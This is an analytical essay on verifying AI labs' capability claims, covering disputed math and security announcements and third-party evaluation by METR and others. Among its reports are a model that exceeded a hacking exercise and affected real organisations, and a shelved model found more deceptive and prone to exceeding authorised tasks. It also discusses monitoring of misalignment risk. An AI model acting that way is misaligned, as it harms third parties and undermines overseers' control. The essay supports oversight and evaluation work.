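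The second failed claim came in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, made a similar post. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them on his website.

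Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". The site marks a problem as open if Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found already published solutions. Weil deleted the post. Bubeck conceded that the model had only found existing papers, and added that this was valuable because such searches are hard.

The correction took about a day. Bloom didn't need to run any tests to make it, and rivals helped spread it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. Economic models of the press predict that competing outlets will expose one another's mistakes, and competing labs did the same here. OpenAI was admired for a day, but the episode hurt its reputation overall.

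The claim that failed in October 2025 would soon have been true. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in 2026 an OpenAI model found a clever solution to a problem that Erdős had posed in 1946. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, also used one of that company's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, a function made of polynomials can be exactly reversed by another set of polynomials if a certain determinant, calculated from the function's derivatives, is a constant other than zero. A single counterexample disproves it, and ordinary algebra software can check the determinant. Within a year, these results had shown that AI could do more than look up old answers, contrary to what readers might have concluded from Bloom's correction.

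### Mythos and the charge of criti-hype

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available because it judged the model too risky. The company claimed that Mythos was better than most security experts at finding software flaws. Many news outlets and commentators repeated the claim, and some readers suspected the warning was marketing.

*Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a passage in which the podcast host Rob Wiblin says that Anthropic's Mythos could turn a bug in the Firefox browser into a serious attack 72% of the time, compared with 1% for the company's previous model, Opus 4.6. The post points out that the test used an imitation of Firefox that lacked some critical defences, and that nearly all of Mythos's successes relied on two bugs that Firefox no longer has. When Anthropic removed those two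 bugs, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time.

Anthropic had run the less flattering test itself, but the 72% figure spread more widely, much as coverage of Llama 4 Maverick dropped Meta's phrase about an "experimental" version. The 72% is still informative because an attacker needs only one usable bug, and Mythos exploited the two it had far more reliably than Opus 4.6. But it greatly overstates the danger to anyone with an up-to-date browser. Comparing Mythos's 4.4% with Opus 4.6's 1% doesn't give the true improvement either, because Opus 4.6's score came from the easier test.

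The post also notes that Mythos's scores on several benchmarks fell significantly when Anthropic counted only the 20% of questions the model was least likely to have memorised. Memorisation may explain the drop, but questions that appear on few websites may also be harder.

The post then suggests that Anthropic had a motive, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and could excite investors by describing a model that wasn't ready for release. One commenter recalled that OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019 and released it that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

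Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, extended the charge to a summer of announcements in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (MIT Technology Review, September 2026). Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026) is a Turkish translation. Gebru and Bender argue that words such as "superintelligence" and "rogue models" move responsibility from the companies to their products. Companies that talk this way market their software as superhuman and avoid answering for what they did.

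An MIT Technology Review column gives the example of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The press presented it as evidence of dangerously independent AI. According to a summary of the column in InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), security experts thought the incident had more to do with OpenAI's carelessness and neglect of basic precautions. This is a good point about responsibility but a weaker one about capability, because a careless company can also have a capable model.

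In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) calls such warnings criti-hype and blames journalists for repeating them. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI would wipe out humanity, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone in roughly the next ten years at 10%. Jones complains that interviewers seldom asked for evidence. Jones considers AI-built biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure serious risks, but argues that constant alarm leaves the public unable to tell a real danger from publicity for a share sale.

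### Replies to the charge

Some commenters on *Against Credulous AI Hype* found the theory hard to believe. They argued that companies that sell to businesses don't usually advertise a product as extremely dangerous, or publish long documents admitting mistakes that outsiders would have trouble finding. This is a reasonable argument about customers, but investors may react differently, since a frightening product can also look valuable.

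Another reply is that Anthropic gave up sales by holding Mythos back. Its annualised revenue had just risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, and Wiblin thought releasing the model would probably push that figure into the hundreds of billions. A company that only wanted attention could have warned about the model and sold it anyway.

Withholding a model costs a company money, but the loss may be small next to what the company gains by impressing investors. Suppose selling Mythos would have added 20% to annual revenue of $30 billion. Each month of delay would cost $500 million in sales, and less in profit. If investors valued the company at $500 billion, a 0.1% rise in that value would make up for a month's delay. If computing power was short, Anthropic would have lost even less, because it could have served Mythos only by serving less of something else. The lost sales are therefore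 some evidence in Anthropic's favour, but they don't settle its motive.

The security firm AISLE reported that much smaller open models could recognise many of the flaws that Mythos had found. One commenter objected that AISLE had shown the models the relevant pieces of code and had not reported how often they raised false alarms. That rate matters because if one piece of code in 1,000 has a serious flaw and a model wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each real flaw. AISLE also sells the software that surrounds a model, so it has an interest in showing that the model matters less. Another commenter replied that AISLE's own system had been finding similar flaws in carefully reviewed software for about six months.

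Anthropic provided better evidence in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), which reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, so halving 128 bits, for example, would cut an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

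HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). They had a strong incentive to defend their own work, so their withdrawal is much stronger evidence than praise from a customer. Nobody had put HAWK into use, and breaking a mathematical scheme is a different skill from attacking a browser. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Mythos was mostly marketing. It doesn't show how much harm a general release in April would have done. It also can't show why Anthropic held the model back, because a warning may be both true and good for business.

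### A correct proof and a dispute over credit

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a $1 million award. The equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as air and water:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity, or internal friction, and *f* is any outside force. The condition ∇·*u* = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. The term (*u*·∇)*u* describes how the flow carries itself along, which can sharpen differences in speed, while viscosity smooths them out. Quanta Magazine explains that nobody knew whether solutions could break down, with some tiny part of the fluid beginning to flow infinitely fast.

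OpenAI's model proved that a fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it, which the prize problem allows. Because the force stays finite and smooth, the infinite speed comes from how the fluid moves in response. However, the small news site The Dreamers pointed out that the proof uses a specially designed force, so it doesn't show that the same would happen without an outside force.

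The proof is correct, and it came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Scientific American wrote that this "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but they don't have to trust the company or follow the whole argument. They could therefore check OpenAI's central claim on the day of the launch, whereas re-testing a new model usually takes days or weeks.

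Customers could not buy the system that found the proof. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI described it as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". About 10,000 copies worked on the problem for 88 hours, which equals about a century of continuous work by one copy if all of them ran throughout. GPT-6 Astra, which was on sale, then spent 17 hours writing and verifying a formal version of the proof. OpenAI disclosed these conditions, so the announcement is less misleading than its headline score for o3 on FrontierMath, but a buyer of Astra would have been wrong to expect the same results.

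OpenAI had also tried the model on the other Millennium problems it believed were still open, and in September the company announced a proof of one. Announcing only the successes would inflate a benchmark score. It doesn't affect whether a theorem is true, but it hides how often the model fails on such problems.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, disputed the credit. He and Alpöge had been using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's programming tool Codex to work on closely related problems, building on research by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had learned of a promising direction from his work, and whether his private material in Codex had contributed.

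Buckmaster also described phone calls on 6 September with Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team. According to Scientific American, he alleged that OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper crediting its model with the solution, and that Bubeck wanted to leave out Alpöge, who worked for a competitor. When Buckmaster threatened to go to the media, he says, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?", which Live Science used as a headline. Buckmaster published his statement just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI made its announcement 12 hours later.

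OpenAI denied using the two mathematicians' data to pursue the proof. It said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but called this unlikely. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches appeared different. Mills also reports that Altman admitted the rumours about Anthropic's models had prompted the effort.

Even a vague rumour can help a great deal in mathematics, where people rarely know whether a problem is within reach. If a lab spends millions of dollars on one problem because of a rumour, instead of spreading the money over fifty, the rumour has contributed to the result. This affects how much credit the model deserves for choosing its target. It matters less for whether the model can find a proof, because a rumour that a solution exists doesn't contain the solution. If OpenAI's team also knew the method,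 as Buckmaster suspected, the model did less on its own than the announcement implied.

Buckmaster and Alpöge went further on 20 November, when they released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the speed can become infinite with no outside force. Terence Tao described it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). The result gives some support to both sides, because it confirms that the two mathematicians had a strong line of research and that AI could contribute a great deal to this kind of mathematics.

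The press did better here than the critics' argument predicts. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) put the striking numbers in its headline but attributed them to OpenAI, and noted that outside mathematicians had yet to review the paper. Washenko (2026), in *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, accepted the result on the day of the announcement and called the question of who deserved credit "murky", which was about right. But reporters had a detailed statement from an accuser and a quarrel between famous people, which also attracts readers, and most launches offer neither.

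OpenAI gained attention and a very strong demonstration. It did not intend to claim the prize, which was in any case worth less than the computing had cost.

### What the mathematicians objected to

Gebru and Bender supported their argument with the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), a joint statement in which mathematicians warned that the technology industry has a commercial incentive to exaggerate what its products can do. The declaration came out on 2 June, three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, so the warning was not about that proof.

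The declaration's "Don't believe the hype" section advises policymakers to consult experts instead of relying on press releases or popular reports. The signatories object that companies publicise results "on market timelines", often without a research paper, and then overstate the role of the tools and understate earlier human work. They also consider it misleading to measure a product's general reasoning by its success at particular mathematical tasks. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reported that more than 150 professors backed the declaration. It had more than 2,100 signatures by the time Columbia News published *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*.

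Secrecy makes the incentive harder to control. Jim Portegies, who convened the group that drafted the declaration, told Scientific American that commercial interest had made work on AI proofs secretive. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but a journal did not publish the methods until more than a year later.

The Navier–Stokes episode partly supports the declaration. OpenAI announced its result quickly, and a bitter argument about earlier human work followed. However, the announcement did not overstate what had been proved. An incentive to exaggerate is a reason to doubt an unchecked claim, but not one that a computer has checked line by line.

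Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a different statement three days after OpenAI's announcement. Tao (2026), one of the 25, reproduced the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but they object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. Mathematicians value such problems because solving one has usually meant that somebody understood something new, which others then simplify and teach. They argue that a rushed announcement leaves no time to isolate the new ideas or cite the people whose work the solution used.

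This resembles the problem of training on the test task. Proving a famous theorem used to be a good sign of new understanding because people could hardly do it without gaining some. If companies now use enormous computing power to prove famous theorems for publicity, they may produce proofs without much new understanding, which would make a proof a less reliable sign of it even if every proof is correct.

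Tao's position had changed. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months before and now called it "that infamous advertisement". A lab gains a lot of credibility from such an appearance, and the expert can't control how the lab uses it.

The medallists' statement drew more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but not all mathematicians agreed with it. Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, explained publicly why he had not signed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the objections would "not age well". He argued that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for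 example, fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Both Nguyen's employer and mathematicians whose standing rests on solving hard problems have a stake in this argument.

### The Unique Games proof

OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, again with a version for Lean. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, described the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which a solver must give each of many objects one of *k* colours. Each rule links two objects, and the colour of one determines the only permitted colour of the other.

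If all the rules can be satisfied together, the puzzle is easy. The solver colours one object, uses the rules to colour the others, and tries another starting colour if that fails. The difficulty begins when nearly all the rules, but not all, can be satisfied. The conjecture is that, for any small number *ε*, with enough colours it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which a share 1 − *ε* of the rules can hold together from puzzles in which at most a share *ε* can.

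The proof settles how well computers can approximate solutions to many other problems. One is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method published in the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. Guaranteeing even slightly more is now known to be NP-hard.

Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a leading specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Lean can't assess novelty. Her judgement also counters the suspicion, left over from the Erdős posts, that AI only retrieves what people have already written.

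Both of these bold claims held, and both concerned mathematics, where a company can publish a claim together with the means of checking it. According to InternetUA, Gebru and Bender observe that programming and mathematics suit AI companies because easily checked answers help them tune their models. Outsiders can also use those checks to catch false claims, so labs have good reason to be accurate in these fields. No program can check whether a model gives sound business advice. The two proofs are therefore excellent evidence that AI can do original mathematics, but we can't infer much from them about how accurately labs describe AI's other abilities.

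### Two accounts of progress at Google

Labs also make claims about how much AI speeds up their own research. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

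Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in recent gains.

A sceptic will trust the October report, which gave measurements, and treat the interview as promotion, because investors and recruits might well prefer a lab whose AI is improving itself. The interview also repeated a phrase that rivals were already using. Alternatively, the lab may have been more candid in the interview, since a lab that expects stricter regulation may want its progress to look unremarkable. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements.

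The statements may both be accurate. Suppose researchers working without AI would have improved the index by 10 points last year and by 7 this year, because the easy ideas are running out. If AI adds 3 points this year, the index again rises by 10. AI is then a major factor, responsible for 30% of the gain, although progress has not sped up. To decide between these readings, outsiders would need the kind of internal records from Google that Anthropic let METR examine. Without them, the report deserves more weight, because it at least defined what it measured.

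### A launch that OpenAI gave up

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

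OpenAI gave up a launch at a bad time, when its main rivals had Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to promote. A lab that cared only about the next headlines would have released the model and played down its faults. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that month.

Commercial caution could also explain the decision. Business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a public failure might have hurt OpenAI more than a month's delay. The episode shows that a lab will sometimes accept a visible loss rather than launch a model as it stands. It doesn't show that OpenAI describes its models' abilities accurately, since it concerned safety. The criti-hype charge fits this case less well than it fits Mythos, because the reported faults made the model sound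 more unreliable than powerful.

| Case | Claim | Who repeated it | Who checked it, and how soon | Who gained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini film, December 2023 | The model responds to live video and speech | Users and news outlets | Bloomberg's columnist, in a day | Google, briefly | Failed; Google had used still images and typed prompts |
| Erdős posts, October 2025 | GPT-5 solved ten open problems | OpenAI staff and users | Thomas Bloom, in about a day | OpenAI for a day, then its rivals | Failed; the solutions already existed |
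| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It beats most experts at finding software flaws and is too risky to sell | News outlets and podcasters | Forum critics and AISLE at first; HAWK's designers in July | Anthropic, which also gave up sales | Strong abilities confirmed; motive and degree of danger disputed |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | An unreleased model solved a Millennium problem | News outlets worldwide | Lean, by the day of the launch | OpenAI | Held; credit disputed |
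| Unique Games, October 2026 | AI proved the conjecture | Computer scientists | Lean, by the day of the release | OpenAI and researchers in the field | Held; a specialist called the construction new |
| Google's use of AI in research, October and November 2026 | No significant speed-up; then, a major factor in gains | Technology and general news outlets | No outside check | Unclear | Unresolved; both statements may be accurate |
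| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model failed OpenAI's own alignment standards | The Wall Street Journal and Reuters | OpenAI, before release | Rivals, and possibly OpenAI's reputation | OpenAI shelved the model and released a later one in November |

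## Third-party evaluation

Anyone with the right software can check a proof written in Lean. To check most other claims about AI, people outside the lab have to test the model or examine the lab's evidence. According to Brundage (2026), AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, consumer products or food supply chains.

Much third-party evaluation concerns safety, which can reverse a lab's usual incentive to make a model look powerful at launch. A lab arguing that a model is safe may want it to look limited, so evaluators have to watch for capability claims that are too low as well as too high.

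### Who tests, and on what terms

Governments do some of the testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published guidance on evaluation in July. Labs sometimes give government institutes versions of a model that customers can't get. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards turned off.

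Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI deliberately gave the model internet access. In nine of the runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI published its own report on 4 August 2026, eleven weeks before Anthropic's analysis, and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

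Nonprofit groups such as METR, Epoch AI and ARC Prize do much of the other testing. Epoch AI and ARC Prize mostly run benchmarks, while METR also examines labs' internal documents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally.

Evaluators are funded in different ways. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, whereas OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems. Tech Policy Press published an article arguing that charitable donations have kept independent testing going but are too small and unpredictable to support it in the long run.

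The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large labs' industry body, recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate" to confirm labs' own findings and add expertise. The lab usually decides when an assessment is appropriate.

Evaluators need early access to a model to publish results in time for the launch coverage, but early access has drawbacks. ARC Prize's early test of o3 covered a different model from the one customers received, and METR agreed to let Anthropic edit its launch-day summary of Opus 5.5. Epoch AI waited for the public version of o3, so its result came four months after OpenAI's announcement.

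### Secret questions on a lab's own servers

Labs rarely give evaluators copies of their best models, so evaluators usually have to send their test questions to the lab's servers. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues warn that the lab could log these questions, which might then end up in the training data of its next model.

An evaluator can ask a lab to promise not to keep the test questions, but can't easily verify that the lab has kept that promise. Withholding the answers protects a test less than it used to, because a lab could use a strong model to work them out. ARC Prize has two hidden sets of puzzles for ARC-AGI-2. It uses one to test commercial models, which run on their companies' servers, and the other to test contest entries, which run without an internet connection. If a company logged the first set, the second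 would still be secret.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoids the problem in its tests of face recognition. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on images the companies have never seen. It often keeps those images secret even after the test.

Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether a test is fair. Suppose two models each solve half of a large pool of questions, and their successes are unrelated. If an organiser keeps only the questions the first model failed, that model will score 0% and the second about 50%, although they are equally good. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed.

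Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions secret while publishing what it is supposed to measure, how it is scored and what evidence shows that the scores are meaningful. The College Board does this for the SAT, the American university entrance exam, by hiding current questions but publishing studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds that evaluators should state what kind of use a test represents, since a specialist may get far more out of a model than a typical user.

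Independent evaluators' tests can be contaminated too. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a collection that METR used to measure time horizons, have public solutions. METR had disclosed this itself. It is unclear how many of the 97 HCAST tasks in METR's benchmark have public solutions, but the number would be about 33 if those tasks were a random selection.

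### A supervised exam for AI models

Wohnig and colleagues want AI tests to work more like university entrance exams, which have strict rules and a supervisor in the room. They built a prototype, PeerBench, in which a community of reviewers writes the questions. Before a test, reviewers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their questions and answers, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes a word. Every model then runs in the same sealed environment, which records all inputs and outputs. Later, PeerBench reveals a random selection of questions so that other reviewers can look for mistakes and questions that were already public.

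Checking a random sample of test questions catches common problems better than rare ones. If five of 100 questions were already public, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 42% of the time.

PeerBench also replaces a fixed fraction of the questions in every round. If it replaced a fifth each time, a lab that had managed to log one round's questions would already have seen 80% of the next round's. Replacing all of them would prevent this, but would make it harder to tell whether a higher score came from a better model or an easier test.

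PeerBench reviewers gain reputation for good work and face penalties for cheating. Any team can enter a model if it pays the computing costs. PeerBench reports separate scores for skills such as mathematics and coding, so a lab can't rely on one flattering overall score.

The biggest practical difficulty is the sealed environment. Labs guard their models as their most valuable property and are unlikely to let a community project run copies of them. If the model stays on the lab's servers, the evaluator again has to trust the lab. For now, PeerBench looks most useful for models that anyone can download. Wohnig and colleagues present it as a supplement to open benchmarks.

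### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists.

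Anthropic argued that its models were probably not hiding any strong abilities, and that the faults it knew about would do little harm. It thought severe unknown faults were unlikely to affect the models' behaviour in general. It also expected monitoring and other safeguards to prevent much of any remaining harm.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the company's reasoning but did not test its models. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither. Its comments led to small changes but did not alter the conclusions.

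Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. This reason for confidence will weaken as the models improve. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

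Readers of the public version couldn't judge Anthropic's monitoring as well as METR could, because Anthropic had left out examples that made Jurkovic and colleagues think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The wording of another section also differed between the public and private versions. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report described AI's speed-up of its research as significant but less than twofold, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the real figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

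Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, but it made the company's AI sound less powerful than the private figures did. Labs have a reason to make their AI sound less powerful when they want to reassure people about risk, and more powerful when they are launching a product.

METR had much more access to internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's companion assessment of research speed, saying the evidence could help other AI developers, but METR was able to disclose the redactions and describe some of what was missing.

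METR's access to Anthropic's evidence has varied widely since its first two reviews of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In its third review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

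| Published | Subject | What METR worked from | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts with and without redactions, internal documents, written answers and staff interviews | Accepted Anthropic's conclusion |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Evidence generally clear, but more analysis needed in places |
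| May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | The report and other non-public material | Accepted the conclusion; found the evidence inadequate |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment | The internal report only | Agreed as a best guess; found the evidence far from adequate |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but warning threshold plausibly crossed |

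### Conditions for independence

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, proposed conditions for independent testing that cover access, payment and the recusal of evaluators with a personal stake in the result. Anthropic's arrangements with METR in October 2026 are much stronger on access than on recusal.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of its conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

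Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The six METR employees depend on Anthropic somewhat for their operations, because they use equipment and office space it provides, but they probably could not examine internal systems otherwise.

Personal ties are harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. These ties are a good reason to choose each review's staff carefully, but a strict rule against them might exclude many of the few people with enough expertise.

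Other labs have made a more general commitment. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording does not specify who pays the evaluators, what they may see or when they must withdraw.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain polluting plants to submit environmental audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 plants. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change the rules for about half of them, chosen at random.

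Under the new rules, auditors went to randomly assigned plants and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams then repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Auditors working under the old rules reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from chimneys. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%, so these auditors had passed at least 52 of every 59 offending plants. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

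The trial shows that auditors can become far more honest when their customers no longer choose and pay them. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together.

Central payment would be fairly easy to copy. The article in Tech Policy Press proposes that labs pool money in a common fund for assessments, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. This would stop each lab from paying its own evaluator. But evaluators would still have reason to please the industry as a whole if the Forum, which is the labs' industry body, also picked them.

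Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors, because there are only a handful of leading AI labs and few evaluators able to examine them. Paying METR from a central pool would also do little to reduce its dependence on Anthropic, since it tested Opus 5.5 without a fee. METR needs continued access more than Anthropic's money, and no fund can provide that access unless labs agree or a law requires it.

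Repeating measurements should carry over best, since a second team can rerun an AI test within days. If ten of an evaluator's 50 published results are false, a second team that repeats ten chosen at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one false result. If only two are false, the chance is 36%. Repeating a judgement about overall risk would be much harder, because competent evaluators can disagree about what the same evidence means.

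### Objections to outside testing

Thorough evaluation takes a lot of work, and even with employee-like access, six people wouldn't have time to read everything. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. Six people reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need almost nine years to read those 9.2 million. Evaluators can also use AI for such searches, though relying on the lab's own model would make them more dependent on the lab.

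The cost is small compared with what labs earn. A fund of $100 million a year would be a third of one per cent of $30 billion, roughly Anthropic's annualized revenue in April. Outside scrutiny can also help before an evaluator has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering material for METR, the company found transcripts its first scan had missed. These revealed a fourth incident, from January.

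Leaks are another worry, since evaluators hold information that rivals and criminals want. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information got out, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on a lab's premises with the lab's equipment, though this gives the lab more control over their work.

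The most serious objection is that evaluators depend on labs for access. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic's evidence sharply and in public, though in its May, October and November reviews it accepted the company's conclusion about the overall level of risk. Anthropic may have been right each time, or METR may have been reluctant to criticise it further. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the evidence.

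*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR researcher in a personal capacity, argues for publishing as much evidence about risk as possible. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the labs, and a company would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Anthropic's redactions in November show that practice is still far from this. But METR was able to disclose that evidence was missing, so readers at least knew they were relying on its judgement.

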